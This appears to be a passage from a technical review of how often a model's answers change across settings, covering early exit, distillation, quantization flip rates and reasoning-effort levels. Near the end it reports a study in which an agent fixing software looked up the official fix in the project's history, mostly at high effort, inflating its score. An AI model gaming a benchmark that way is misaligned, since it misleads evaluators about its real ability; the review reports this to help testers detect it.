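Other evidence suggests that distillation can raise agreement by itself, as can shared weights with joint training. MatFormer used no distillation, so shared weights and joint training were enough in that case. Distillation may also be enough without shared weights, since Godey and Artzi cite a 2024 study by Zhou and colleagues that used it to align a draft model with the model that checks its output. But we can't find distillation's contribution by subtracting the gains of 11.5% and 5.7%, because the models differ in size and design,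 and the separate pairs may have started from different levels of agreement.

Training four versions of a suite would separate the causes.

| | No distillation | Distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Separate weights | Baseline | Effect of imitation alone |
| Shared weights | Effect of sharing alone | Effect of both |

Godey and Artzi trained most of these at a smaller scale. In suites of models with 50, 100 and 200 million parameters, average perplexity was 20.05 for separate models, 20.22 for shared weights without distillation, and 20.07 for shared weights with distillation. They didn't measure token agreement for these suites, which would have shown how much sharing adds to agreement and how much more distillation adds.

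Taghibakhshi and colleagues judge two newer flexible models, Nemotron Elastic and Star Elastic, by benchmark accuracy, as Zhang and colleagues do for Accordion. Those scores don't show how often a model's versions give the same answer. Star Elastic's largest and smallest versions scored 88.5% and 78.5% on AIME 2025, so they could agree on anything from 67% to 90% of answers. High agreement is plausible because every size learned to imitate the same parent model. Accordion's training included no such imitation between depths, so there is less reason to assume that its answers are stable.

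### Guaranteeing a limit on disagreement

All the models above run at a setting someone has chosen, but a model with early exit can stop at a different layer for each input, depending on how confident it is. In *Consistent Accelerated Inference via Confident Adaptive Transformers* (2021), Schuster, Fisch and colleagues showed how to choose the stopping rule so that the answer differs from the full model's on no more than a chosen share of inputs. Their method adapts conformal prediction, a statistical technique that uses past errors to guarantee an error rate on new cases.

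1. Keep the full model's weights fixed, and add a small output unit after every layer except the last, so that each layer can give an answer.
2. For each of these layers, train a small classifier to score how likely the layer's answer is to match the final one. This doesn't require an answer key, because running the full model shows whether the answers match.
3. Run a fresh set of inputs through all the layers. For each input, find the layers whose answers differ from the final one, and record the highest score that any of them received. Skip inputs on which every layer matches.
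4. Choose a tolerance, say 5%. Add one infinite value to the recorded scores, and set the threshold at the 95th percentile of the list.
5. In use, stop at the first layer whose score exceeds the threshold. If none does, run the whole model.

Suppose step 3 records 99 scores. With the infinite value, the list has 100 entries, and the threshold is the 95th smallest. If a new input resembles the earlier ones, its highest mismatched score is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking, so it has at most a 5% chance of exceeding the threshold. If the score doesn't exceed the threshold, no layer with a mismatched answer can trigger a stop, so the model's answer must match the full model's.

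The infinite value keeps the guarantee valid when the sample is small. With fewer than 19 recorded scores, the 95th percentile is infinite, so the model never stops early and saves no computation.

Schuster and colleagues tested the method on a 24-layer model with three classification tasks: judging whether film reviews are positive (IMDB), checking claims against Wikipedia (VitaminC) and sorting news by topic (AG News).

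| Task | Guaranteed agreement | Measured agreement | Average layers used | Accuracy | Full model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 95% | 97.2% | 10.8 | 92.7% | 94.0% |
| IMDB | 90% | 94.4% | 9.0 | 90.8% | 94.0% |
| VitaminC | 95% | 96.9% | 16.8 | 89.0% | 90.6% |
| VitaminC | 90% | 93.8% | 15.3 | 86.9% | 90.6% |
| AG News | 95% | 97.1% | 10.2 | 92.5% | 94.4% |
| AG News | 90% | 94.3% | 8.4 | 90.3% | 94.4% |

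Measured agreement was always higher than the guarantee, partly because of the inputs skipped in step 3. On those inputs, the model agrees with the full model no matter where it stops. If they make up 40% of the total, a 5% limit on disagreement among the rest amounts to a 3% limit overall. The method is also stricter than necessary, because it counts a high-scoring mismatch at a late layer even when the model would have stopped earlier with an answer that matched the full model's.

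Most of the changes made a right answer wrong. IMDB has only two possible answers, so every change either makes a right answer wrong or corrects a wrong one. At the 95% guarantee, 2.85% of answers changed and accuracy fell by about 1.3 points, so roughly 2.1% of answers went from right to wrong and 0.8% from wrong to right. Small rounding errors tend to cause nearly equal numbers of both kinds of change, but stopping early removes computation that improves answers on average.

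Schuster and colleagues overstate what the guarantee implies for accuracy. They say a model with tolerance ε keeps at least a fraction 1 − ε of the full model's performance. But all the disagreements could be on questions the full model gets right, so the guarantee only ensures an accuracy of at least a − ε, where a is the full model's accuracy. If the full model is right half the time and ε is 5%, accuracy could fall to 45%, below the 47.5% their claim implies. The overstatement is small for the models they tested, whose accuracies were above 90%.

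The guarantee depends on the new inputs coming from the same population as the calibration inputs. The technical condition is exchangeability, which means that any ordering of the old and new inputs would have been equally likely. A service that calibrates on film reviews has no guarantee for legal questions, and a service whose users gradually change what they ask will lose the guarantee without warning.

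Even when that condition holds, the limit applies only on average. For example, if 10% of inputs are hard, a model whose early answer differs on 40% of those and 1% of the rest still meets a 5% limit, because total disagreement is 4.9%. An operator who cares about a particular group of users has to calibrate and test on that group separately.

The tasks also had one short answer per input. Godey and Artzi note that a team led by Schuster applied early exit to language models in 2022. A limit on disagreement per token would guarantee much less for written text, since even rare mismatches between tokens can make most long replies differ.

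### Correct answers that later layers undo

The method from Schuster and colleagues treats the last layer's answer as the standard, but a model can produce the right answer at an earlier layer and a wrong one at the last. In *Towards Anytime Classification in Early-Exit Architectures by Enforcing Conditional Monotonicity*, Jazbec, Zhang and colleagues (2023) measured how often this happens in image classifiers. They aimed for conditional monotonicity, which means that extra computation never makes the answer to a particular input worse.

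In one widely used network, average accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, rose from each exit to the next. But the network gave the right answer at one exit and a wrong one at a later exit on about 30% of the photographs. The probability it assigned to the correct class fell by at least 50 percentage points at some point on about a quarter of the photographs. For one photograph, that probability was about 75% at the second exit, almost zero by the fourth, about 80% at the fifth and sixth, and almost zero again at the last.

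Stopping at the fifth exit would give the right answer for that photograph but fail a test of agreement with the full network. A limit on disagreement can therefore force a model to keep computing until it reaches a wrong answer. Such a limit is reasonable if the operator wants the faster service to match the full one, but it is a poor way to choose the most accurate stopping point.

Jazbec and colleagues reduced the problem without retraining the network. At each exit, their method sets negative class scores to zero and multiplies the result by the scores from all earlier exits, giving later exits more weight. A zero at any exit therefore rules out that class at all later exits. On CIFAR-100, the share of photographs for which the network found the correct answer and then lost it fell from about 30% to about 13%, and average accuracy improved slightly. The method works less well when there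 are few classes. For fewer than five, they recommend the simpler method of keeping the most confident answer so far.

They also point out that a network could satisfy their criterion perfectly by giving the correct class a probability of zero at every exit, so they check accuracy as well. Agreement has the same weakness, because a model that answers "B" to every question gives the same answers at every setting.

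### Training a model to agree with itself

A developer who wants higher agreement can train for it directly. Godey and Artzi's distillation is a way of doing this, although they use it to improve the smaller models as well as to align them. Each smaller model minimizes

L = (1 − α) L_text + α L_imitation,

where L_text is its error in predicting the actual next token, L_imitation is its error in predicting the largest model's probabilities, and α, set to 0.3, controls the balance between them.

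When the largest model is wrong, the two parts of this objective conflict. For a given text, the smaller model minimizes L by giving each token a probability of (1 − α) times its true probability plus α times the largest model's. Suppose token A has a true probability of 1, but the largest model gives A a probability of 0.1 and B a probability of 0.9. With α at 0.3, the smaller model minimizes L by giving A a probability of 0.7 + 0.03 = 0.73, so it still chooses A. With α at 0.6, A gets only 0.4 + 0.06 = 0.46 and B gets 0.54, so the smaller model makes the same mistake as the largest one, which raises agreement but lowers accuracy.

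Training could also raise agreement by making the larger model more like the smaller one. Godey and Artzi partly prevent this by treating the largest model's probabilities as fixed when they calculate the imitation error. But the models share layers, so training the smaller ones still changes weights that the largest one uses, and its accuracy needs checking too. In their suite, the largest model was nearly as accurate as a separately trained model, scoring 53.3% across seven benchmarks compared with 53.5%.

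If a model gives the same answer at two settings on 97% of new questions, a user who switches between them will get the same answer 97% of the time, even if the model was trained to make the settings agree. But that training removes most of the figure's value as evidence of anything else. Agreement between two independently trained models is some reason to believe their answer, but if one was trained to copy the other, a match may only show that the copying worked.

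A smaller model trained to imitate a larger one on web pages may match it closely on similar text but diverge on a request it should refuse or on a long calculation. A tester should therefore measure agreement on kinds of prompts that the imitation training didn't cover, and separately count the correct answers the smaller model loses and gains relative to the larger one, to see whether it is copying mistakes.

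Testing a model at settings that its training skipped is also useful. Devvrit and colleagues built models of intermediate sizes by using different fractions of the neurons in different layers. They had never trained these combinations, but found that they also behaved consistently with the largest model. The PHDS version of Apple's six-expert model is a partial example, since it was fine-tuned with only four and five experts but tested for agreement with four and six.

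Schuster and colleagues avoid the problem by using agreement only to decide when to stop. They keep the full model's weights fixed, so its answers can't become more like those of the early layers, and they set the threshold using inputs that were not used in training.

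## Testing compressed copies against the original

Developers usually don't train a compressed copy of a model to agree with the original, so high agreement between the two is better evidence of reliability than high agreement between models trained to match. Researchers have compared dozens of copies with their originals and found that a copy can keep the original's score even though some of its answers, from under 1% to more than 10%, change from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

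### Flips under quantization and pruning

In 2024, Dutta and colleagues introduced flips as a measure for testing compressed language models. They argue that compression is meant to produce a stand-in for the original, not a more capable model, so testers should measure how much a copy differs from the original as well as how well it scores. In 2021, Xu and colleagues had already judged compressed versions of BERT, an older language model, partly by whether they predicted the same labels as the original.

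Dutta and colleagues tested five chat models from the Llama 2 and Yi families, with 6 to 70 billion parameters, on seven benchmarks of knowledge, common sense and word prediction. The table gives the range across models on MMLU. Some methods round a model's activations, the intermediate values its layers pass on, as well as its weights.

| Method | Net accuracy change (points) | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
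| GPTQ, 8-bit weights | −0.01 to +0.15 | 0.3–1.4% |
| LLM.int8(), 8-bit weights and activations | −0.55 to +0.05 | 2.5–4.2% |
| SmoothQuant, 8-bit weights and activations | −2.36 to −0.24 | 3.7–13.6% |
| AWQ, 4-bit weights | −1.00 to −0.15 | 4.1–7.7% |
| GPTQ, 4-bit weights | −1.71 to −0.14 | 4.3–9.4% |
| bitsandbytes, 4-bit | −2.07 to −0.78 | 5.7–10.9% |

Across all seven benchmarks, most copies scored within one point of the original and nearly all within two. The number of bits does not reliably predict the number of flips. On Llama2-70b, GPTQ with 8-bit weights flipped 0.26% of answers, while LLM.int8(), also at 8 bits, flipped 3.32%, close to the 4.26% that GPTQ flipped with 4-bit weights.

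The highest figure in the table, 13.6%, comes from a SmoothQuant copy of Llama2-7b whose accuracy fell by 2.4 points, so it is a poor example of answers changing while accuracy stays steady. SmoothQuant was also the only method that the researchers ran in different software, which can flip answers by itself. The paper reports a worse result for the version of Llama2-7b without chat training, where SmoothQuant flipped 28.5% of answers and accuracy fell by 8 points.

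On the GSM8K mathematics problems, Cohere's Command R+ scored 69.522% both in its original form and at 8 bits, but 12.4% of its results flipped. GSM8K has 1,319 problems, so the 8-bit copy lost 82 correct answers and gained 82 others. Dutta and colleagues don't report a repeat of the original run, so background disagreement may account for some of the 164 flips.

Flips were rarer in larger models and on easier tests. The researchers attribute the difference between tests to a wider gap between the probabilities of the top two answers on easier ones. The 4-bit bitsandbytes copies of Llama 2 flipped 10.7% of MMLU answers at 7 billion parameters, 8.1% at 13 billion and 5.7% at 70 billion. On PIQA, an easier test of physical common sense, the same copies flipped 6.1%, 5.1% and 3.8%.

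Pruning gave similar results. Gromov and colleagues reported in 2024 that removing a model's last few layers barely affects its benchmark scores. When Dutta and colleagues did this to Llama2-13b, the flip rate on MMLU rose almost linearly with the number of layers removed, and began rising before accuracy changed. It also rose steadily as they pruned more weights with Wanda, which sets the least important individual weights to zero. SliceGPT, which deletes whole rows and columns of the weight matrices, caused many flips even when it deleted little.

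Across the quantized copies, flip rates on MMLU had a rank correlation of 0.98 with KL divergence, so the two measures ordered the copies almost identically. The copies were easy to order because they ranged from nearly identical to the original to badly damaged. Singh cites a finding from *Displacement Is Not Direction* that measures based on KL divergence stop ranking copies reliably when all of them are close to the original. A buyer is most likely to be choosing between copies that close.

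Perplexity, the other usual test of a compressed model, can hide changes in the same way as accuracy, because a fall in one token's probability can cancel a rise in another's. When Dutta and colleagues added random noise to a model's log-probabilities, perplexity stayed at 5.70 while the share of tokens the model predicted correctly fell from 61.3% to 21.5%. The demonstration exaggerates the problem, because a working model's probabilities must sum to one, and perplexity can stay constant under that much noise only without that constraint.

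### What public evaluation records show

Singh surveyed other people's published evaluation records for the same pattern. He or she matched each compressed model's results with the original's, question by question, and kept only questions with identical prompts. This gave 1,707 comparisons, each between one copy and its original on one task, for models with 1.3 billion to 405 billion parameters.

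The median flip rate was 12.0% and the median net accuracy change was 2.2 points, a ratio of 5.4. The ratio within a single comparison was usually lower, with a median of 3.85 among comparisons where accuracy changed. In 145 comparisons the copy had the same accuracy as the original, but in 128 of these it got different questions right. The median flip rate among the 145 was 7.2%. In the most extreme case, a 4-bit copy of Baize-7B lost 34 right answers and gained 34 others on a set of 198 geography questions.

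The fivefold ratio depends on the size of the tests as well as on compression. If losses and gains were equally likely, the net change would come from chance alone and would shrink as the test grew. With a flip rate of 12%, the median net change would be about 1.7 points on 200 questions but only 0.2 points on the full 14,042 questions of MMLU, so the ratio would be about 7 on the small test and 60 on the large one. In the survey, 1,311 of the comparisons cover a single MMLU subject, with about 250 questions on average. Multiplying a published accuracy change by five to estimate the flip rate would therefore be a mistake. Singh points out that exact ties in accuracy are also more likely on small tests.

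The older records come from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking where volunteers submitted quantized versions of models from 2023. The newer ones come from Neural Magic and Red Hat, which published results for their own 4-bit and 8-bit versions of Llama 3.1.

| | Older community copies | Newer vendor copies |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 1,398 | 309 |
| Median flip rate | 13.7% | 4.8% |
| Median net accuracy change | 2.6 points | 0.9 points |
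| Significant difference in accuracy | 26.5% | 6.1% |
| Equivalent within 2 points | 4.9% | 17.2% |

Singh treats the lower flip rate in the newer group as a real improvement in compression, but differences in the tests or the models could also have contributed. The counts for each benchmark show that the two groups have no benchmark in common. The older group was tested on MMLU, HellaSwag, ARC, Winogrande and GSM8K. The newer group was tested on GPQA, MuSR, BBH, IFEval, MATH and MMLU-Pro, and many of its models are much larger. On MATH, the newer copies had a median flip rate of 14.1%, about the same as the older copies' 14.0% on MMLU. The finding that answers flip less on GPQA than on MMLU has the same limitation, since those two figures describe different copies.

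The survey's 1,707 comparisons also come from far fewer copies. MMLU has 57 subjects, so the 1,311 single-subject comparisons amount to 23 copies, and the counts in the newer group correspond to about eight. The older group includes a copy only if someone chose to submit both it and its original, and the newer group consists of one vendor's reports on its own products. Singh therefore presents the survey as a description of the public record, not of quantization in general. The flip rates also include background disagreement, which can't be separated out because the records contain no repeated runs.

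About 69% of the older comparisons and 78% of the newer ones showed neither a significant difference nor equivalence within 2 points, so for most of these copies the public results don't show whether accuracy changed by an amount that matters.

### Choosing between two compressed copies

People who want to run a model at 4 bits often have to choose between copies made with different methods. Two such methods, GPTQ and AWQ, use calibration text, a small sample of passages that the software runs through the model to determine how to round its weights. Singh tested whether the choice of passages affects which method scores higher.

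The experiment used five samples of 128 passages each, all from one large collection of web text. GPTQ and AWQ were given the same samples, producing ten compressed copies of each of four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Singh scored the copies on all of MMLU and on 1,000 GSM8K problems. In five of the eight combinations of model and test, GPTQ scored higher with some samples and AWQ with others.

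The two reversals on MMLU are convincing. With Llama-3.1-8B, AWQ led by 1.4 to 4.7 points on four samples and GPTQ led by 1.8 points on the fifth. The flip rate between the copies implies a standard error of less than 0.4 points, so the choice of test questions can't explain the swing. The three reversals on GSM8K are less convincing. In each, one method's lead never reached two standard errors, so a different set of 1,000 problems might not have shown a reversal.

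A comparison based on one copy from each method can therefore favor the wrong method. Averaging over the five samples was more reliable. When Singh repeatedly redrew the samples and questions at random, the average ranking reversed less than 5% of the time in six of the eight combinations.

The flip rate between the GPTQ and AWQ copies ranged from 11.3% to 29.4%, and the median ratio of flip rate to score difference was 12.7. Singh says the ratio is high because two copies at the same precision are closer to each other than to the original. This may be true of their scores, but the flip rates for the smallest model don't support it. Its GPTQ and AWQ copies differed from each other on 18.8% of MMLU questions and 29.4% of GSM8K problems. On smaller subsets of the same tests, they differed from the original on an average of 19.9% and 28.7%. Replacing a GPTQ copy with an AWQ copy could therefore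 change about as many right-or-wrong results as compressing the original did.

### Results by bit width

In September 2026, Qamar and colleagues compared five small models with copies at 8, 6, 4 and 2 bits in llama.cpp formats. Formats with names ending in "_0" use the same precision throughout, while those with "_K" in the name keep more bits for the more sensitive parts of the model. These are the ranges across the five models on 1,530 MMLU questions.

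| Format | Net accuracy change (points) | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit (Q8_0) | −0.3 to +0.2 | 0.3–1.1% |
| 6-bit (Q6_K) | −0.5 to +0.3 | 0.8–2.2% |
| 4-bit, mixed (Q4_K) | −0.8 to +0.1 | 2.5–3.9% |
| 4-bit, uniform (Q4_0) | −1.6 to 0.0 | 2.9–6.1% |
| 2-bit (Q2_K) | −3.1 to −0.9 | 7.6–13.1% |

The mixed 4-bit format caused fewer flips than the uniform one in all five models and used at most half a gigabyte more memory. Flips rise steadily as the number of bits decreases, while accuracy hardly changes until the number reaches 2.

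These low flip rates may not hold for better models. The originals scored only 29% to 34% on four-option questions, where guessing would score 25%. Because they got about two thirds of the questions wrong, the flip rate could also leave out many changes from one wrong answer to another.

The yes-or-no tests from Qamar and colleagues show that agreement can be misleading when a model gives the same answer regardless of the question. On BoolQ, a reading test, Gemma-2B answered yes every time at every precision, so its flip rate was zero. On CausalBench, a test of causal reasoning, it answered no every time until the uniform 4-bit format changed 98.7% of its answers. Even then, its accuracy only fell from 50.1% to 48.9%.

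A higher score can be just as misleading. Compressing LLaMA-3.1-8B to 2 bits raised its BoolQ accuracy from 44.3% to 62.2%, with a flip rate of 72.3%. Its new scores exactly match those of a model that always answers yes. A tester can catch this by counting how often the model gives each answer at each setting.

Rababah and colleagues also tested four models in llama.cpp formats from 8 to 2 bits. The table shows flip rates calculated from their joint correctness figures.

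| Model | ARC, 8-bit | ARC, 4-bit (Q4_K) | ARC, 2-bit | HellaSwag, 8-bit | HellaSwag, 4-bit (Q4_K) | HellaSwag, 2-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 22.3% | 21.5% | 27.9% | 8.5% | 8.9% | 8.9% |
| Vicuna-7B | 27.3% | 28.3% | 28.7% | 17.8% | 17.3% | 17.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 16.2% | 16.0% | 18.4% | 6.3% | 6.2% | 7.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 21.3% | 21.8% | 25.3% | 9.2% | 9.2% | 10.2% |

These figures are hard to believe at face value, because they imply that 8-bit rounding changes many answers and that further rounding changes few more. Rounding errors grow as the number of bits falls, and Qamar and colleagues, whose paper shares several authors with this study, found a flip rate of about 1% at 8 bits and roughly ten times that at 2 bits.

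Two other results in the paper, along with the very low kappas on Winogrande, suggest that the originals and the copies were tested differently. Vicuna-7B's score on HellaSwag rose from 37.4% to 48.8% at 8 bits, an improvement that rounding is very unlikely to cause. Mistral-7B's perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 5.54 in the original to 6.98 at 8 bits, but was only slightly higher at 4 bits, at 7.06. A difference in software, prompts or scoring between each original and all its copies would explain both jumps.

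The comparison among the copies is still useful. For Llama-3.2-3B, accuracy on ARC was 62.8% at 8 bits, 62.0% at 4 bits and 54.2% at 2 bits. This fits the other study's finding that accuracy falls mostly at the lowest precision. Rababah and colleagues compared each copy only with the original, so the figures don't show how many answers changed between the 8-bit and 4-bit copies.

### What published claims leave out

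Singh audited 16 claims by developers that a compressed model matched its original or lost a negligible amount, to find out whether readers could check them. Seven came from papers introducing compression methods, and nine from model cards, company blogs and software documentation. Ten used only words such as "negligible". The other six gave a measured number but did not declare an acceptable margin in advance.

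For five of the claims, too little was reported for Singh to judge whether the test was large enough. The LLM.int8() paper and a Meta post about quantized Llama models, for instance, presented their main evidence only as a chart. Of the other eleven, ten had enough questions for a margin of 2 points. The exception was the GPTQ paper, whose test had 1,838 questions when the audit's formula required 2,010. Singh considers that result uncertain because the requirement depends on an assumed flip rate. With the correction for statistical power, however, the test is slightly too small even at the low end of Singh's range of flip rates.

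Small samples were therefore not the main weakness in these claims, at least for a margin of 2 points and with each claim's benchmarks pooled. Pooling can still hide a loss on one benchmark. A reader needs the results for each question to look for such losses or to count flips, and none of the 16 sources released these for the tests behind its claim. Red Hat's card for a 4-bit Llama-3.1-8B bases its claim on 42,701 questions, far more than necessary, but the question-by-question results it links to are from other benchmarks.

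### Checking a claim of "no loss in accuracy"

Dutta and colleagues tested Yi-6b and an 8-bit copy of it made with LLM.int8(). Both versions scored 62.95% on MMLU, so a developer releasing the copy could truthfully report "no loss in accuracy on MMLU".

MMLU has 14,042 questions and 3.62% of the results flipped, so the 90% confidence interval for the net change in accuracy extends about 0.26 points either side of zero. The copy would pass an equivalence test with a margin of half a point, so the claim about accuracy is well supported on MMLU.

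The copy's answers differed from the original's on 5.2% of the questions. The copy lost about 254 right answers, gained as many, and changed from one wrong answer to another on about 220 questions. This is good enough for an application that can tolerate 6% disagreement, but not for one that can tolerate only 5%.

Some of that disagreement could be background noise, which Dutta and colleagues did not measure. But they also tested a GPTQ copy of the same model with 8-bit weights in the same software, and only 2.0% of its answers differed from the original's. Background noise therefore probably changed no more than about 2% of answers, and LLM.int8() caused most of the remaining disagreement.

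The note also mentions only one benchmark. The same copy's results on the other six were less even.

| Test | Net accuracy change (points) | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.00 | 3.62% |
| HellaSwag | −0.14 | 1.81% |
| Winogrande | −0.31 | 5.05% |
| PIQA | −0.38 | 3.53% |
| ARC Challenge | −0.94 | 4.18% |
| ARC Easy | −1.05 | 2.74% |
| LAMBADA | +0.79 | 3.24% |

On the 2,376 questions of ARC Easy, these figures correspond to 45 losses and 20 gains. If the two versions were equally accurate, the chance of at least 45 losses in 65 flips would be less than 0.2%, which is low enough to treat the fall in accuracy as real even after allowing for the seven tests. ARC Easy had a lower flip rate than MMLU, so a reader who looked only at flip rates would have missed the fall.

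The developer could use these results to support a longer note: "Accuracy on MMLU is within 0.3 points of the original's, but 5.2% of answers differ. Accuracy on ARC Easy fell by about one point."

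## Testing across levels of reasoning effort

People who raise a model's reasoning effort hope that it will correct some of its answers, whereas people who compress a model or drop some of its experts hope that its answers will stay the same. If a model gave the same answer to every question at low and high effort, the extra reasoning would have corrected no mistakes. A tester therefore needs to know how many answers changed and whether the changes were corrections or new mistakes.

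### Why gains and losses need separate figures

Suppose a model answers 100 questions at low effort and again at high effort, and its accuracy rises from 70% to 80%. Low effort is the reference setting, so a gain is a question the model gets right only at high effort.

| | High effort right | High effort wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low effort right | 66 | 4 | 70 |
| Low effort wrong | 14 | 16 | 30 |
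| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The two levels are both right or both wrong on 82 questions, so right/wrong agreement is 82%. Answer agreement is between 66% and 82%, depending on how often the two levels give the same wrong answer on the 16 questions they both miss. Neither figure could exceed 90% given these accuracies, so a developer who required 95% agreement would rule out the improvement in accuracy.

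Right/wrong agreement would also be 82% with 4 gains and 14 losses, but accuracy would fall from 70% to 60%. The net change doesn't show the number of losses either, since 24 gains and 14 losses would also raise accuracy by 10 points.

In the example, raising the effort from low to high makes 4 of the 70 right answers wrong, or 5.7%, and corrects 14 of the 30 wrong answers, or 47%. A user needs both rates to decide whether to raise the effort. A user who lowers the effort to save money loses 14 of the 80 answers that were right at high effort, or 17.5%.

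Extra effort can also make a model worse overall. *CaveBench* (2026), a test of physical reasoning from images, compares low and high effort on the same 200 questions. Sol rose from 59.5% to 74.0%, but Gemini fell from 15.5% to 8.0%, so Gemini must have got at least 15 questions right at low effort and wrong at high effort. Sol improved from 4 right out of 10 to all 10 on one type of apparatus but fell from 7 to 5 on another, although a fall of two questions could easily be chance.

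### The effort requested and the effort used

Unlike changing the number of experts, asking a model for more or less reasoning may not fix the amount of computation. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, two Qwen models solved GSM8K problems with prompts telling them to keep their reasoning under a given number of tokens. The table gives the average number they used over five seeds (random starting points for sampling).

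| Tokens requested | Qwen3-8B used | Accuracy | Qwen3-30B-A3B used | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 433 | 92.0% | 397 | 97.3% |
| 512 | 667 | 90.0% | 479 | 94.0% |
| 1,024 | 735 | 89.3% | 565 | 96.7% |

Quadrupling the requested compute raised actual use by only 70% in the smaller model and 42% in the larger one. A tester who relied on the requested figures and found high agreement would report that the model's outputs were stable across a fourfold increase in compute, when the actual increase was much smaller.

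The book recommends a hard limit on tokens instead, but a limit can stop the model from answering. When Qwen3-8B had 256 tokens for its reasoning and answer together, it used them all on reasoning and scored 8.4%. A hard limit on reasoning should leave enough tokens for a final answer.

The named effort levels that companies offer are not much more dependable. Preet, Lin and Patel (2026), in *ReasonLab*, found that GPT-5 still reasoned on 18.2% of questions when they requested no reasoning, using an average of 1,369 tokens on those questions. Conversely, in one experiment in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026), Claude Opus 5 produced visible reasoning in only 21.8% of its responses at maximum effort, compared with 68.3% under other conditions that were also nominally at maximum effort.

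The effort level a customer requests may not reach the model. Some customers buy access through relays, companies that pass requests on to the model's provider, and a relay can save money by quietly lowering the effort. In *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?*, Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026) designed a test for this that needs no access to the original provider. It sends each question twice, at the effort the customer paid for and at a lower one, in random order. If the relay treats both requests alike, either answer is equally likely to be the better one, so the paid level would have only a 0.8% chance of giving the better answer seven times in a row.

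Six of the seven commercial relays tested failed on at least one model. A failure doesn't prove cheating, since the test works only if the higher level gives better answers, and it could certify only 20 of 27 models to begin with. But a failure is a reason for testers to go directly to the provider where they can.

### Small returns once reasoning is on

Preet and colleagues also measured how much a larger reasoning budget improves accuracy on multiple-choice questions. Turning reasoning on raised accuracy by 12.74 points for GPT-5.4 and 2.10 points for Claude Sonnet 4. With reasoning on, raising the budget from 1,024 to 8,192 tokens added only 0.48 to 2.10 points in four model families. The models used just 7 to 20% of the larger budget, so most of the increase could not have affected accuracy.

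They compared the budgets on the same questions but ran each question only once per budget, so it is unknown how often two runs at the same budget would disagree. They also report only net changes. GPT-5.4 went from 73.37% to 73.94% on 4,348 questions, a net gain of about 25. The number of questions whose result flipped could be anything from about 25 to more than half of them.

With the small budget, Claude Sonnet 4 used 406 reasoning tokens per question and scored 68.11%, the same as with no reasoning budget. Either the reasoning changed nothing, or it corrected as many answers as it spoiled. Preet and colleagues kept every response, so they could check which happened. They did make this kind of comparison between two Llama models, and found 645 questions that only the first answered correctly and 287 that only the second did.

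*Late but Valuable* (2026) reports a similar plateau on 1,200 decision problems, with one response per problem at each level. Low effort clearly beat a fast mode, but high effort did no better than medium. Higher effort also had a drawback that accuracy doesn't measure, as the share of answers that arrived within ten seconds fell from 99.8% at low effort to 91.1% at high effort. An application with a ten-second deadline could not use nearly 9% of the high-effort answers, even if they were all correct.

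Accuracy can also appear to rise and fall as the budget grows. In *Increasing the Thinking Budget is Not All You Need*, Iacobacci, Qian and colleagues (2025) made models reason for a minimum number of tokens by inserting the word "Wait" whenever a model stopped early. On AIME 2024, Qwen3-8B scored 63% with a minimum of 6,000 tokens, 53% with 10,000, 73% with 20,000 and 67% with 24,000.

Little can be concluded from these swings. The test has 30 problems, so the fall from 63% to 53% is a net loss of three. The problems were the same at each budget, but the paper gives only one score per budget, with no repeats and no results for individual problems. Yuan and colleagues found that changing only the hardware and batch size can move a small reasoning model's score on this test by a similar amount.

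### Right answers that a model abandons

A model can reach the right answer partway through its reasoning and then switch to a wrong one. *Thinking Past the Answer* (Caldarella, Talon et al., 2026) calls this harmful overthinking and distinguishes it from verbose overthinking, where the model continues reasoning after reaching the right answer but doesn't change it.

One study measured harmful overthinking by cutting a finished piece of reasoning after each step and making the model answer from what it had written so far. To prompt each early answer, the study added a line beginning "Oh, I suddenly got the answer to the whole problem." A question counts as a case of harmful overthinking if any of the early answers is right and the final one is wrong.

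Taken together, five models that reason about images had the right answer at some point but lost it on 11% of multiple-choice questions and 24% of questions with free-form answers. The average score may not show this at all. On one set of multiple-choice questions, ThinkLite-VL scored 75.7% without reasoning and 75.1% with it, but it lost a right answer on 9.2% of the questions.

These rates probably overstate the harm, because the measure gives the model many chances to be right by luck. A model that guessed at random among four options after each of ten steps would hit the right one at least once 94% of the time. Caldarella and colleagues reply that luck would produce a higher rate on multiple-choice questions, but the rate on those questions is lower. This is a fair point but not decisive, since the two kinds of question may also differ in difficulty and in how long the model reasons about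 them. Their method follows a single piece of reasoning per question, so it can't show how much of the instability is ordinary randomness. A second full run of each question would help to measure that.

The rate also does not show how many correct answers a user would lose by raising the effort. It is based on comparing each final answer with earlier answers from the same reasoning, as in the studies of early-exit networks. A low-effort response is usually not the first part of a high-effort one, because the model writes a new response each time and many developers train their models to reason differently at each level. Also, only someone with the answer key can identify the best stopping point. Simply stopping earlier shortened the reasoning but did not reduce harmful overthinking.

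### Whether the reasoning itself changes

Xue, Uddin and Wang (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Reasoning Steps in Thinking Code LLMs*, compared the reasoning that OpenAI's o3-mini wrote at low, medium and high effort for the same 100 programming tasks. On a scale where identical texts score 1, the similarity between levels was about 0.6 for short strings of characters and about 0.74 for words and word pairs. The researchers conclude that the model keeps the same logical structure and varies its phrasing.

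The figures support neither that conclusion nor the opposite one. Two texts about the same task will share many words even if their logic differs. More importantly, Xue and colleagues report no comparison between two runs at the same level. Effort would have made no difference to the wording if two medium-effort runs also scored 0.6, but a large difference if they scored 0.9.

The model solved 46 tasks at low effort, 54 at medium and 52 at high. The paper describes this as stable but doesn't report which tasks the model solved at each level. Between low and medium effort, the outcome could have changed on as few as 8 tasks or as many as 88.

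The evidence of a change is better for AI agents, which take many steps and use tools. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.6-sol on 44 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, which asks a model to fix real software. The project's history sometimes contained the official fix, and the model looked it up on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and on 75.0% at the highest effort tested.

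The model's score rose with reasoning effort from 61.4% to 77.3%, a net gain of seven tasks. With the history removed and internet access restricted, it scored 59.1% at both effort levels. Most or all of the apparent benefit of effort probably came from finding the answer in the history or online, so testers should check how a model achieved its gains before attributing them to better reasoning.

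### Counting tasks gained and lost

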